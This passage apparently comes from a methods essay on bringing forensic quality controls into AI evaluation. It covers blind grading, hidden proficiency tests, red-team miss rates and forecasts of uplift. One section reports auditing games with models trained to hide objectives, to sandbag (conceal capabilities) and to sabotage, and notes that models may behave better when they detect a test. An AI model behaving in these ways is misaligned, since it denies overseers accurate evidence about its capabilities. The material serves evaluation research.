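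The no-verdict condition is essential because without it, the organisation would know that "pass" and "fail" produce different answers, but not whether either had pulled graders away from what they would have decided alone. It is also worth recording both scores and decisions, because irrelevant information can affect one without the other. Stewart and Kukucka asked 149 members of the public to compare a suspect's photograph with three faces, each with a randomly assigned software confidence score. People rated the face with the top score as the most similar, but were no more likely to pick it as the culprit.

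A study of this size can miss smaller effects. If a verdict raised the share of missed faults from 15 to 20 percent, 200 judgments per condition would produce a statistically significant difference only about a quarter of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect, the organisation would need about 900 faulty protocols judged under each condition. A null result should come with a margin of error so that readers can see how large an effect is still possible.

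### Controls

Cooper and Meterko recommend four controls. Laboratories should give examiners less irrelevant information, control the order in which they receive the rest, provide several samples for comparison instead of only the suspect's, and have a second examiner repeat the work without knowing the first result. An AI evaluator can combine these in one procedure, run by a case manager who sees everything but grades nothing:

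1. The case manager gives each answer a random code, removes the five items in the table and puts all the answers in the same format. Answers from older models and from people go into the same batch, so that graders cannot assume they are looking at the new model.
2. The grader receives the answer, the task, the rubric and the list of equipment, then records a verdict, a reason and a level of confidence. The software locks this first verdict.
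3. The case manager releases any further material that the grader needs, such as an expert's solution to the same task. The grader may revise the verdict but must explain the change, and both versions stay on file.
4. A second grader repeats steps 2 and 3 without seeing the first grader's work.
5. The case manager compares the two final verdicts and sends disagreements to a third expert, who also judges the answer before reading the others' reasons.
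6. When every grade is final, the case manager gives the statistician the list that links the codes to models and experimental arms.

Steps 2 and 3 adapt a forensic technique called linear sequential unmasking. A fingerprint examiner using it documents the print from the crime scene before looking at the suspect's, which guards against the sort of circular reasoning that contributed to the Mayfield error. Similarly, a grader who reads an expert's solution first may look for departures from it and fail a different method that would also work.

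The case manager can make mistakes too, especially by removing relevant information. Graders should be able to ask questions, and the case manager should send each answer to everyone grading that task and keep a log. In a small team, the person who ran the uplift trial may be tempted to grade as well, but they know which group each participant was in.

The second grading is worth doing only if it is independent. If the case manager sends only surprising or borderline answers to a second grader, the grader can infer from the request that the answer was one of these. Choosing the answers at random avoids this. The second grader will catch fewer errors if both graders tend to miss the same faults, as the fingerprint studies showed.

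The case for these controls rests more on evidence of bias than on evidence that the controls reduce errors. Pena and colleagues found no benefit from withholding or redacting information, and call for more research on redaction. However, removing names and locking first verdicts take very little effort, so both make sense even if the benefit is uncertain. Grading everything twice is expensive, so an evaluator could first run the worked test to find out whether its graders are easily swayed.

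### The objection that context makes experts more accurate

Curley and colleagues argue that bias is not the same as error. Police usually have some reason to suspect the person whose fingerprints they send in, so more pairs match than would match by chance, and an examiner who leans towards a match will often be right. Curley and Munro add in The Open University's *CSI* that examiners use context to decide which tests to run. They cite a rape and murder case in which detectives asked a laboratory to look only for semen, and the laboratory missed blood that turned out to be crucial.

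The second point supports using a good case manager. Someone has to know enough about the crime, or the AI evaluation, to ask the right questions, but someone else can judge the answers.

The first point is partly true. In their face-recognition experiment, Curley, Breese and colleagues sometimes gave people a statement that a face matched the person in a video. When it really did match, the statement made people faster, more confident and more accurate. The hypothetical automated grader would help in the same way if it were usually right. Suppose it correctly fails 90 percent of faulty protocols. Graders who see its verdicts would then miss

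0.9 × 9% + 0.1 × 26% = 10.7%

of the faults, compared with 15 percent if they worked alone.

That improvement depends on the hint staying reliable. If the automated grader caught fewer than about 65 percent of the faults, perhaps because a new model made subtler mistakes, human graders would do better without the hint. A grader's belief, learned from experience, that models' weapons protocols always fail has the same weakness. It improves accuracy only until a model writes a protocol that works, which is what the evaluation is meant to detect.

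Even a reliable hint can make the final decision worse. Thompson calls this the criminalist's paradox. An examiner who hears about a confession may reach the right answer more often, but the jury then counts the confession twice, once directly and once through the examiner. A capability assessor can make the same mistake. Suppose a model's benchmark score raises the probability that it has a dangerous capability from 50 to 80 percent. An equally strong and independent result from an uplift trial would raise it to 94 percent. But if the trial's graders knew the benchmark score and followed it, the trial adds no evidence, and an assessor who believes 94 percent is overconfident.

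Thompson also tested the objection in a simplified legal system, where a conviction depends on an eyewitness and a forensic examiner, and convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. When 90 percent of suspects were guilty, the lowest thresholds gave the best overall outcome but raised an innocent suspect's chance of conviction from 0.6 to 8.1 percent. The legal system should decide whether that is acceptable, and examiners who hear only the police's account are badly placed to do so. Similarly, the developer's policy and the assessor, not the grader, should determine how cautious the evaluation is.

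An evaluator can get most of the benefit of a good hint by using it after the grader has finished. Suppose a human and an automated grader judge each protocol separately, their errors are independent, and a third expert settles any disagreement. If the automated grader misses 10 percent of faults and the human misses 15 percent, both will miss the same fault 1.5 percent of the time. If the human sees the automated verdict first and misses 26 percent of the faults the automated grader missed, the figure rises to 2.6 percent. The third expert won't review these shared errors, because the two graders agree. However, separate grading would require the third expert to review 22 percent of the faulty protocols instead of 15.5 percent.

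## Testing experts during routine work

A black-box study measures how well graders performed during the study. Six months later, some may have left, others may have grown careless, and newer models may be making subtler mistakes. The graders also knew that someone was checking their answers, which may have changed how they worked. An evaluator can repeat a test at intervals to see whether performance has changed, and can hide test items in graders' normal work to see how they perform on an ordinary day.

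### Declared tests

Most forensic proficiency tests are declared, meaning examiners know they are being tested. Accreditation bodies require laboratories to take part, and the laboratories usually buy the tests from a commercial supplier. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) compares proficiency tests to calibration checks on a measuring instrument. Nobody should trust an instrument that fails the check, but one that passes may still give wrong readings in the field.

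The usual complaint is that the tests are too easy. On firearms tests from Collaborative Testing Services (CTS), a major supplier, examiners generally err 1 percent of the time or less. CTS's customers are laboratories that need to pass, and its president has acknowledged commercial pressure to make the tests easier. CTS warns that its results do not establish error rates for the profession, but people often cite them in court as evidence of an examiner's skill.

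Laboratories can also give a declared test special treatment. Researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control compared medical laboratories' results on declared and disguised samples. Most laboratories got perfect scores on the declared samples, but the same laboratories scored at least 27 percentage points lower on the disguised ones. Some had given the declared samples to their most experienced staff, analysed them repeatedly or sent them to another laboratory.

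A declared test can also produce an unusually bad result. In 2023 CTS sent about 280 examiners a bullet from a known gun and four others to compare with it, none from that gun. One came from a different type of gun, and 98 percent of examiners correctly eliminated it. The other three came from one other gun, and examiners wrongly matched them to the known gun 19 percent of the time. A committee of the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners, the main professional body, ruled out swapped samples and attributed the errors to the examiners' decisions. Some examiners had assumed that at least one bullet must match. One thought their laboratory no longer allowed inconclusive answers, so chose the definite answer that seemed closest.

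Scurich and Albright put more of the blame on how the profession trains, tests and checks its examiners. The test bullets also varied so much that one laboratory that bought two sets found adequate marks in one and inadequate marks in the other. The 19 percent figure is therefore no better than the usual 1 percent as an estimate of errors in casework, since both depend heavily on which bullets the supplier included.

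Declared tests are still useful for screening human graders before they start work. Someone who approves a protocol that heats bacteria to 82°C should not be grading. But an easy test cannot show which of the competent graders are best, and people who know they are being tested may look harder for faults than they would during routine work.

### How Houston disguises its tests

US military drug-testing laboratories have slipped known samples into their work since the 1980s, but have not published the results in scientific journals. The Houston Forensic Science Center, a public laboratory independent of the police, has published many of its results. It began these tests in September 2015 with four fake samples in its toxicology section, and later extended them to drugs, DNA, fingerprints, firearms and digital evidence. It aims for the tests to equal about 5 percent of each section's caseload.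 The programme was still running about ten years after it began, according to the center's *Board Packet 01.9.26* (2026).

The disguise depends on case managers, who handle most communication between the police and the analysts. The centre introduced them in 2015, partly to keep irrelevant information away from analysts. They also make it harder for an analyst to contact a detective and discover that a case does not exist. A separate quality division invents each case. Police officers let the division put their names on the requests, the police let it reserve genuine case numbers, and the evidence passes through the police property room like evidence from any other case.

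The quality division also obtains or makes the evidence. For toxicology, it buys blood containing known amounts of alcohol. For fingerprints, volunteers handle objects such as sunglasses and knives, and the county sheriff's office adds their prints to its database under false names. For firearms, staff fire their own guns or ones the police were about to destroy, and mark the bullets with ink that shows only under ultraviolet light. They once fired into a cow's liver to make the bullets look less pristine.

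Analysts have noticed some of the tests anyway. One analyst processing fingerprints objected that "no one holds a crowbar like this", and a firearms examiner said that a gun smelled familiar. Toxicology analysts noticed that the handwriting on the forms was neater than most police officers', so the quality staff began writing with their other hand. Analysts also recognized several fake blood samples because a case manager had put them in the same rack with almost consecutive case numbers.

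The centre's director, Peter Stout, learns about these clues through a standing bet. An analyst who correctly reports a test gets a $10 coffee-shop gift card, and one who mistakes a real case for a test pays Stout a dollar. In about four years, Stout gave out roughly a dozen cards and collected a couple of dollars. If 5 percent of cases are tests, an analyst who guesses at random loses 45 cents per guess on average, so analysts do better to report only cases that look suspicious. If more than about 9 percent were tests, random guessing would make money.

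### What the Houston tests found

*The Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2021) reports that analysts had completed 901 of the 973 test cases by the end of 2018 and had recognised 51 of them, or 6 percent, as tests. The centre judged all 901 results satisfactory. If the cases had all been alike, this would put the failure rate below about 0.3 percent. But at least 381 were toxicology cases, and only 25 were firearms cases. Satisfactory results in all 25 firearms cases are compatible with a failure rate as high as 11 percent.

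A "satisfactory" result can also include mistakes. Gardner, Neuman and Kelley (2021), in *Latent print quality in blind proficiency testing*, examined 376 prints from 144 of the centre's test cases, which probably included many of the same ones. Examiners made no false positives, but they did make other types of error. When the database contained the right person, only 41.7 percent of searches produced a list that included them. A declared test that only gives examiners two prints to compare would not reveal this problem, because it skips the search.

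*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) analysed 51 cases completed between December 2015 and June 2021. Eleven examiners made 570 determinations with no false matches or false eliminations. However, they answered "inconclusive" in 31 percent of comparisons between items from the same gun and 74 percent of comparisons between items from different guns. The centre had deliberately made some of the comparisons hard, so these percentages may not represent ordinary casework.

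The results are a better measure of the laboratory's procedure than of any one examiner, because two examiners had to agree on each conclusion. The second examiner could usually see what the first had decided. Scurich and Albright cite a European study of real firearms cases in which the odds of disagreement were five times as high when the second examiner did not know the first's conclusion. Houston's second check may therefore have caught fewer mistakes than an independent one would have. The centre also lost the answers to 12 comparisons because staff had not marked the bullets or the ink had rubbed off.

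### When examiners recognise a test

Because examiners recognised some of the tests, researchers could check whether people behave differently when they know they are being tested. In 2025 the psychologist Nicholas Scurich published an analysis of the firearms data with Stout and other colleagues. Examiners who realised a case was a test were 43.5 percent more likely to answer "inconclusive", according to Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence*. A relative increase of that size would raise an inconclusive rate of 40 percent to about 57 percent.

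If this finding is correct, declared studies make examiners look less decisive than they are at work. The studies may also understate how often examiners make definite mistakes, because an examiner who answers "inconclusive" to a difficult case avoids the risk of a wrong match. Itiel Dror argued in a letter to a journal that the Houston data refute the validity of all the black-box studies so far.

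Dror's conclusion is much too strong for this evidence. All 11 examiners worked in one laboratory, and only three recognised tests. Examiners did not recognise tests at random, so the recognised cases may have differed from the others in ways that also made them harder to decide. For example, examiners in a Dutch programme spotted tests because the tests contained cartridge cases from several guns of the same type. If Houston's examiners used the same clue, the cases they recognised would have included more comparisons between different guns, which produced more inconclusive answers anyway.

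Other researchers have also objected. Max Guyll, who led one of the declared firearms studies, told Undark that several issues prevent firm conclusions, but would not discuss them on the record. Todd Weller, a forensic scientist, complained that the paper quoted Weller's testimony without important context, and that comparing one laboratory's tests with national studies was "comparing apples to oranges". Stout also doubted that the results would apply to all of the country's roughly 900 firearms examiners. Scurich said that the criticisms had little substance.

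The editor of the journal that published the analysis said the journal had begun investigating the paper because of concerns about it. The investigation was under way in March 2026, and the journal has apparently not announced an outcome or a retraction since. Until the journal announces a result, the 43.5 percent figure is best treated as a reason to run a better experiment.

Stronger evidence exists for the Hawthorne effect, the general tendency of people to change their behaviour when they know someone is watching. In *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation*, hospital staff's compliance with handwashing rules was 24 percentage points higher when observers were open about what they were doing. The effect on graders could differ in both size and direction. Some might concentrate harder and catch more faults, while others might avoid risk by answering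 "unclear".

An evaluator could measure the effect on its own graders by labelling a random half of its test items as tests. It would need roughly 380 labelled items and 380 unlabelled ones to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in "unclear" answers from 20 to 29 percent, about the size of the Houston effect.

### Hiding tests in a grading team's work

AI evaluators can copy most of Houston's procedure, and a realistic test item is easier to make as a text file than as a bullet. They should tell graders when hiring them that some items will be tests, but not which ones.

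**How many items to seed.** For a team with a lot of work, making 5 percent of items tests is a reasonable starting point, but the number of tests matters more than the percentage. In Houston's firearms section, 5 percent is about one case a month. A developer with only 300 answers to grade before a release would get about 16 tests at 5 percent. To get 100, it would have to make a quarter of all the items tests, and graders who saw that many planted faults might start to expect them. Such a developer would do better to combine results from several evaluations or rely on a black-box study beforehand.

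**How to disguise seeded answers.** Seeded answers should arrive through the same software as real ones, spread over the whole grading period, with the same formatting and the same kind of code number. They should come from the model under test or a similar one, and include both sound and faulty work. In Houston, neat handwriting and a gun's familiar smell gave tests away. Similarly, graders may notice prose that a specialist has corrected or recognize a protocol from an earlier study.

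The evaluator then needs to check whether the disguise worked. *A part-declared blind testing program in firearms examination* (Kerkhoff, Stoel and colleagues, 2018) describes how the Dutch police slipped 21 tests into the work of a national laboratory that also completed 779 real cases. After every case, examiners recorded whether they thought it was a test. They suspected 3 of the 21 tests (14 percent) and 8 of the real cases (1 percent), so the disguise mostly worked. Examiners believed seven of the tests were real because the police had submitted them as if they came from Caribbean islands. Grading software could include the same question after locking the grader's verdict, and the evaluator could pay a small reward for correct suspicions.

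**Who holds the answer key.** The person who knows which items are tests should not grade, supervise graders or have a stake in the model's score. Houston's quality division reports directly to the centre's management for this reason. Some other staff have to know part of the answer. The fingerprint supervisor, for example, makes sure no examiner gets the same fake person twice. CSAFE, a US forensic statistics centre, reports that in the firearms section even the managers who assign cases do not know which ones are tests. In an AI evaluation, software can space the items out and prevent repeats, so nobody who assigns work needs the key. An outside organisation could hold it to make the developer's results more credible.

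The key holder also has to remove the seeded answers before anyone calculates the model's score, because they could distort it. Houston faces a similar risk with its mock cartridge cases, which could link an invented crime to a real gun if they entered the national ballistics database. The key holder should store the correct answer to each item, and the reason for it, somewhere safer than on the item itself.

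**What to record.** For each grader, the key holder should count how many faulty items the grader saw and how many of those they missed, how many sound items they saw and how many of those they wrongly failed, how often they answered "unclear", and how many tests they recognised. If a second grader checks each item, the software should save both graders' original verdicts. Houston's agreed conclusions show whether the laboratory got the right answer, but a developer also needs to know who made a mistake and whether the second grader caught it.

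Comparisons over time are fair only if the test items stay equally difficult. The key holder can reuse some items each quarter with graders who have not seen them. If the team misses more faults in those items than before, the increase is not due to harder tests.

### What 100 checks can detect

Suppose ten biologists each grade 200 protocols, and 5 percent of the protocols are tests. That gives 100 tests, 50 with sound protocols and 50 with faulty ones, so each biologist grades five of each. At half an hour per protocol and $100 an hour, the tests cost $5,000 in grading time.

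An earlier black-box study put the team's miss rate at 15 percent, so the key holder expects seven or eight misses in the 50 faulty items. The key holder needs to decide in advance how many misses will trigger an alarm. The table shows how well some possible rules would work if every check were independent. A false alarm is one triggered when the true miss rate is still 15 percent.

| Problem | Alarm | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting the problem |
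|---|---|---|---|
| The team now misses 30% of faults | 13 or more misses in 50 | 3% | 78% |
| The team now misses 20% of faults | 13 or more misses in 50 | 3% | 19% |
| One grader misses 50% of faults | 3 or more misses in that grader's 5 | 3% | 50% |
| The same grader, after four rounds | 7 or more misses in that grader's 20 | 2% | 94% |

One round of checks would probably reveal that the whole team had become twice as likely to miss a fault, but it would usually not reveal a smaller decline. It would also give a poor estimate of any one grader's performance. An ordinary grader has a 3 percent chance of triggering a false alarm in a given round, so with ten such graders there is a 24 percent chance of at least one false alarm. The key holder should therefore combine each grader's results over several rounds before drawing firm conclusions about anyone.

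This programme is too small to measure very low error rates, since graders could get all 50 sound protocols right and still have a true error rate of nearly 6 percent. The checks also provide little information about kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant.

### After an error

When a grader misses a seeded fault, the key holder should first ask a specialist to confirm that the fault is real, without telling the specialist the grader's verdict. If it is real, the response should depend on whether the error is isolated. A team with a 15 percent miss rate will miss several faults in every round, and re-grading everything after each miss would be wasteful. The key holder can record isolated errors and explain them to the grader after the evaluation, since explaining them sooner would reveal which items were tests.

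If a grader's errors trigger an alarm, the evaluator should stop giving that person real items and have someone else re-grade a sample of their work. In the example, each biologist has graded 190 real answers. A colleague who cannot see the original grades could re-grade 40 of them, chosen at random, in 20 hours. If only a few grades change, the alarm was probably bad luck. If many change, the evaluator should have the other 150 answers re-graded, and then the person's earlier work, going back to the last period when their results were good.

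Retraining should address the cause of the errors. An examiner who thinks inconclusive answers are forbidden needs to learn the policy, and more practice with a microscope will not help. After retraining, the grader should pass a new set of hidden tests before their verdicts count again. If the whole team triggers the alarm, its members are unlikely to re-grade one another's work reliably. The evaluator should then bring in outside specialists and check whether the rubric has changed or a new model is making unfamiliar mistakes.

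The developer should disclose how many test items it seeded, how many of each kind graders got wrong, how many graders recognised as tests, and whether re-grading changed any published result. It may be tempted to publish these figures only when they are flattering. Kerkhoff and colleagues guarded against this by announcing their study in a journal beforehand and promising to publish the results whatever they were. A developer could make the same promise before its first round of tests, so that outsiders would notice if it later withheld a bad result.

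## Measuring what red-teamers miss

Hidden test items work for measuring graders' errors because graders judge one answer at a time. A red-teamer searches through everything a model might say, and the main error is missing a problem. If a red-teamer reports eight problems, or none, the share they missed can't be calculated because nobody knows how many there were to find.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that red-teaming may miss important classes of risk, and that a team's make-up and instructions can significantly change what it finds. An evaluator can estimate how much a team misses by planting flaws in a model and counting how many it finds, or by having two teams search separately and comparing their findings.

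### Planting flaws in a model

In an auditing game, one group gives a model a known flaw and a second group tries to find it without being told what it is. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a game in which Anthropic asked four teams of human researchers to find the hidden objective of a model it had trained to conceal it. Three teams succeeded. That is a miss rate of 25 percent, but with only four teams the 95 percent confidence interval runs from below 1 percent to 81 percent, and all four teams were looking for the same flaw.

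Adding more teams is difficult. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* explains that people cannot play the same game twice, because they learn the answer, and that recruiting enough expert auditors for meaningful statistics is nearly impossible. The company therefore gave the game to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. An agent working alone succeeded 13 percent of the time, and a system that pooled many agents' findings succeeded 42 percent of the time. Tools for searching the training data and inspecting the model's internal workings were key to winning, so red-teamers who can only chat with a model might miss more. The agents also failed in some ways that people would not, so their miss rate is a poor substitute for a human one.

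A later game was closer to a dangerous-capability evaluation because the flaw was sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it can do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave five models, two of which were sandbagging, to a team of three or four people. In the first phase, the team could question the models and examine their internal activity. In the second, it could also train them further.

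| Phase | Time | Sandbagging models caught | Honest models wrongly flagged | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without training | 160 person-hours | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| With training | 80 more person-hours | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |

Tossing a coin for each model would have given 2.5 correct answers on average. After the first phase, the team was confident that only one of the five models was fit to deploy, and that one was sandbagging. In the second phase the team caught it, but cut its confidence that the other sandbagging model was sandbagging from 93 to 49 percent, partly because it lacked time. Later analysis suggested that the team would probably have caught this model too if it had run its best test on the right task. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that one team and a handful of models are too few to give a reliable detection rate. The people who made the models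 were also trying to make the sandbagging hard to detect, so flaws that arise by accident may be easier to find.

People do much better when a model isn't hiding anything. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic trained three models to sabotage the company's work but not to conceal it, and mixed them with two benign models. One experienced auditor, working with an AI agent, identified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's summaries and scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent had collected evidence against the other two but lost it when condensing thousands of transcripts, and the auditor recovered it by reading the most suspicious transcripts. The result is encouraging, but catching three out of three saboteurs is compatible with a miss rate as high as 63 percent.

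The miss rate can depend more on which flaw is planted than on who searches for it. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in 56 models and had an AI agent investigate each model repeatedly. With ordinary chat, the agent missed a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 4 of 64 runs (6 percent) and a tendency to defer to users in 47 of 64 (73 percent). When it could also read transcripts from another auditing program, the miss rates were 42 and 36 percent. They also varied widely with how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model. An evaluator who plants only one kind of flaw in one way could therefore get almost any miss rate.

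Evaluators can measure how often red-teamers miss dangerous capabilities by planting harmless stand-ins in a model. For example, an outside organisation could train copies of a model to give instructions for making an invented poison, each in different circumstances. Suppose 12 red-teamers each spend a day on each of five copies, three with a planted flaw and two without. That gives 36 chances to find a flaw and 24 chances to raise a false alarm. If the red-teamers find the flaw in 24 of the 36 cases, they miss a third of flaws like these in a day's search. At $100 an hour and eight hours a day, the test costs $48,000 in red-teamers' time.

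The organisation should use many different flaws, for the same reason that a black-box study needs many different cases. It should also record when each red-teamer found the flaw. If most discoveries came late in the day, a longer search would probably have found more. The real miss rate may still be higher than the measured one, because red-teamers who know there may be a planted flaw have a reason to keep looking.

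### Comparing two independent teams

Planted flaws show how well a team searches, but not how many problems remain in the model a developer wants to release. Capture–recapture, which ecologists use to count animals, can estimate that number. Software engineers have used it to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection, according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026).

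Suppose team A finds 20 problems, team B finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. Team B found half of team A's problems, so it presumably found about half of all the problems. If 15 is half, the total is 30:

estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the teams found 25 different problems, so about five remain undiscovered. Chapman's formula, a common correction for small numbers, gives a total of 29.5. The margin of error is about 7 either way, so anywhere from zero to about 11 problems could remain.

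This calculation assumes that the teams search independently and that every problem is equally easy to find. Red-teamers with similar training will usually break both assumptions. If both teams write only in English, and another 30 problems appear only in other languages, the teams' lists would not change and the estimate would still be 30, but the true total would be 60, with 35 undiscovered. Shared habits increase the overlap between two lists, and a large overlap makes the search look nearly complete.

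*HoF-Bench* (2026), a test in which AI models search for 95 known software flaws, shows how much similar searchers can miss. The best model found 65 flaws in four attempts. One attempt by each of the four leading models would find 68 on average, and ten models together found 84 in a total of 40 attempts. No model found the other 11, so comparing the models' findings could not have revealed them.

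A small overlap does not prove that two teams think differently. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) had AI models search the same code twice. Depending on the model, between 35 and 83 percent of all the confirmed flaws appeared in both runs. Teams A and B share 10 of 25 problems, or 40 percent, which could happen even if they had identical habits.

Nothing in the estimate shows when its assumptions have failed. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used the method on incomplete logs of AI agents' actions, where the true number was known. When each log lost records at random, the 95 percent interval contained the true number about 95 percent of the time. Theodoro then made losses a fifth more common among actions that one of the three logs could not record. The interval then contained the true number only 19 percent of the time, although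 it was barely wider than before.

Dividing the work between teams causes the opposite error. If team A concentrates on viruses and team B on chemicals, they might share only two problems, and the estimate would rise to 150. Specialisation is a good way to find problems, but capture–recapture requires both teams to look for the same kinds of problem. Someone outside both teams should also decide in advance what counts as the same problem. If that person missed two of the ten matches, the estimate would rise from 30 to 37.5.

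An evaluator can use planted flaws to check whether two teams are too alike. Suppose the evaluator plants ten flaws in a model and each team finds six. Independent teams would have three or four of these in common, on average. If both teams find the same six, capture–recapture estimates a total of 6 × 6 / 6 = 6, although the evaluator planted ten. The estimate for the model's natural problems is probably too low as well, and the evaluator should recruit a third team with a different background.

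### What a clean result supports

Sometimes no team finds anything. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much reassurance this should give. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 test prompts, the 95 percent upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is about 1 in 174. For rarer failures, a clean result is likely even when the model is dangerous:

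| True rate of harmful answers | Chance that 520 prompts find none | Chance that 10,000 find none | Chance that 100,000 find none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 37% | Almost 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 90% | 37% |

Suppose a developer thinks the rate is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 200. After 520 clean answers, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50 to 7 percent. If the two possible rates are instead 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, it falls only to 44 percent. Kaur assumes that an evaluator could run at most 100,000 prompts. If the higher rate is below about 1 in 72,000, and the alternative is still half of it, even that many clean answers cannot halve the odds in favour of the higher rate, and the developer needs another kind of evidence.

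Test sets often contain many variations on the same request, which are no more independent than repeated judgments by one grader. With 25 variations of each request and a correlation of 0.1 among them, 520 prompts provide only about as much information as 150 independent ones. The bound applies beyond the test only if the prompts resemble what real attackers would ask.

Expert red-teamers can provide much stronger evidence with far fewer attempts, because they adapt to what the model does. For the same reason, Kaur counts an expert's whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts. The value of a clean campaign depends on two rates that an auditing game can measure:

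likelihood ratio of a clean result = (1 − hit rate) / (1 − false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of campaigns against flawed models that report a flaw, and the false alarm rate is the share of campaigns against sound models that report one. With a hit rate of 90 percent and a false alarm rate of 10 percent, a campaign that reports no flaw is 0.11 times as likely with a flawed model as with a sound one, so it reduces a 50 percent chance that the model is flawed to 10 percent. If the false alarm rate is 85 percent, the same hit rate reduces that chance only to 40 percent. Readers therefore need a developer to report its red-teamers' false alarm rate as well as their hit rate.

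A second independent campaign with the better rates would reduce the chance from 10 to about 1 percent. But if red-teamers always miss the same tenth of flaws, further clean campaigns by similar people would hardly reduce it below 10 percent. Testing is similarly limited if the model behaves better when it detects a test, because red-teamers' hit rate on a planted flaw would then overstate their chance of catching the real one.

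Developers who test a model on ordinary tasks can estimate how likely the next session is to reveal a kind of failure that nobody has seen. The classic Good–Turing estimator divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of sessions. If 30 kinds of failure have each appeared once in 1,000 sessions, the estimated chance is 3 percent. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on this chance that remains valid even if a developer checks it after every session and stops testing as soon as it is low enough.

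Showing with 95 percent confidence that the chance was below 10 percent took an average of 3,045 recorded sessions of AI coding agents. Letting an AI model label most of the sessions cut the number of more reliable labels needed from 3,045 to 896, but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. The method is useful for deciding when to stop looking for common failures, but it provides little information about a rare attacker whose requests are unlike those in the sample.

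### Findings wrongly called dangerous

Red-teamers can also report a danger that isn't there. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes an automated red-teaming run with many apparent successes, most of which were refusals that repeated the harmful phrase. The paper estimates that scorers that look for telltale phrases flag about 90 percent of real successes and 30 percent of harmless replies. If 50 of 1,000 attempts really succeed, such a scorer flags 45 of them along with 285 harmless replies, so only about 14 percent of the replies it flags are real successes.

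A person would rarely mistake a refusal for help, but might believe that a fluent protocol works when it would fail in the laboratory. People can also read too much into odd behaviour, as the team in the sandbagging game did when it flagged all three honest models.

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) checks whether reported problems recur in independent trials and whether experts confirm a sample of the findings. An evaluator needs both checks because a model can consistently give instructions that don't work.

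For the first check, someone other than the finder should follow the recorded steps in new sessions. Failing to reproduce a problem does not prove the finding was false. If a model gives a dangerous answer 5 percent of the time, there is a 60 percent chance that ten new attempts will not produce it. For the second check, a specialist should judge the original output without knowing who reported it or how serious that person thought it was. The evaluator can add some outputs known to be harmless or dangerous to measure the specialist's own errors.

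Suppose red-teamers report 60 findings and rate ten of them severe. The specialist checks all ten and rejects three, then checks 20 of the other 50, chosen at random, and rejects four. That suggests ten of the 50 are false, which with the three rejected severe findings makes 13 of 60, or 22 percent. Calculating the false positive rate instead requires a count of harmless cases, which the copies without planted flaws provide. If red-teamers raise three false alarms in their 24 days with those copies, the rate is 0.125 false alarms per day of searching.

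The evaluator should remove false findings before using capture–recapture, because they lengthen a team's list without adding to the overlap. If five of team A's 20 problems were false and team B reported none of them, removing them would lower the estimated total from 30 to 15 × 15 / 10 = 22.5. The teams would then have found 20 real problems, leaving two or three undiscovered instead of five.

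## Testing forecasts and threshold decisions

After graders and red-teamers finish, a capability assessor has to predict what people could do with the model outside the test. Developers can rarely check these predictions when they need to. In 2025, however, forecasters predicted the result of a laboratory trial before it was known, so their errors can be measured.

### Forecasting a laboratory trial

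The non-profit Active Site ran the 153-person laboratory trial that CSIS cited. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The researchers recruited people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus leading AI models with the safety filters off. Over eight weeks, participants were given goals but no protocols for tasks that represent stages in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

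The answer key was based on instruments that counted living cells, read the DNA and measured the virus, rather than on expert opinion. The staff assessing the samples did not know which group each one came from. The researchers still had to choose the pass marks, and they lowered the one for virus production after the study ended but before learning who was in which group.

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict what share of each group would complete all three core tasks. The respondents were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

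| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The median forecast was about 5 percentage points too high for the internet group and 22 points too high for the AI group. Random variation could explain the first error, because if novices with only the internet really had a 12 percent chance of success, five or fewer of 76 would succeed about 9 percent of the time. Random variation cannot plausibly explain the second error, because a 27 percent chance of success would produce four or fewer successes among 77 people less than once in a million trials.

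The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, apparently mainly because they overestimated what beginners can do in a laboratory. Their medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by only 1.3, compared with 2 for the superforecasters. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so the results are weak evidence that superforecasters are better at such predictions.

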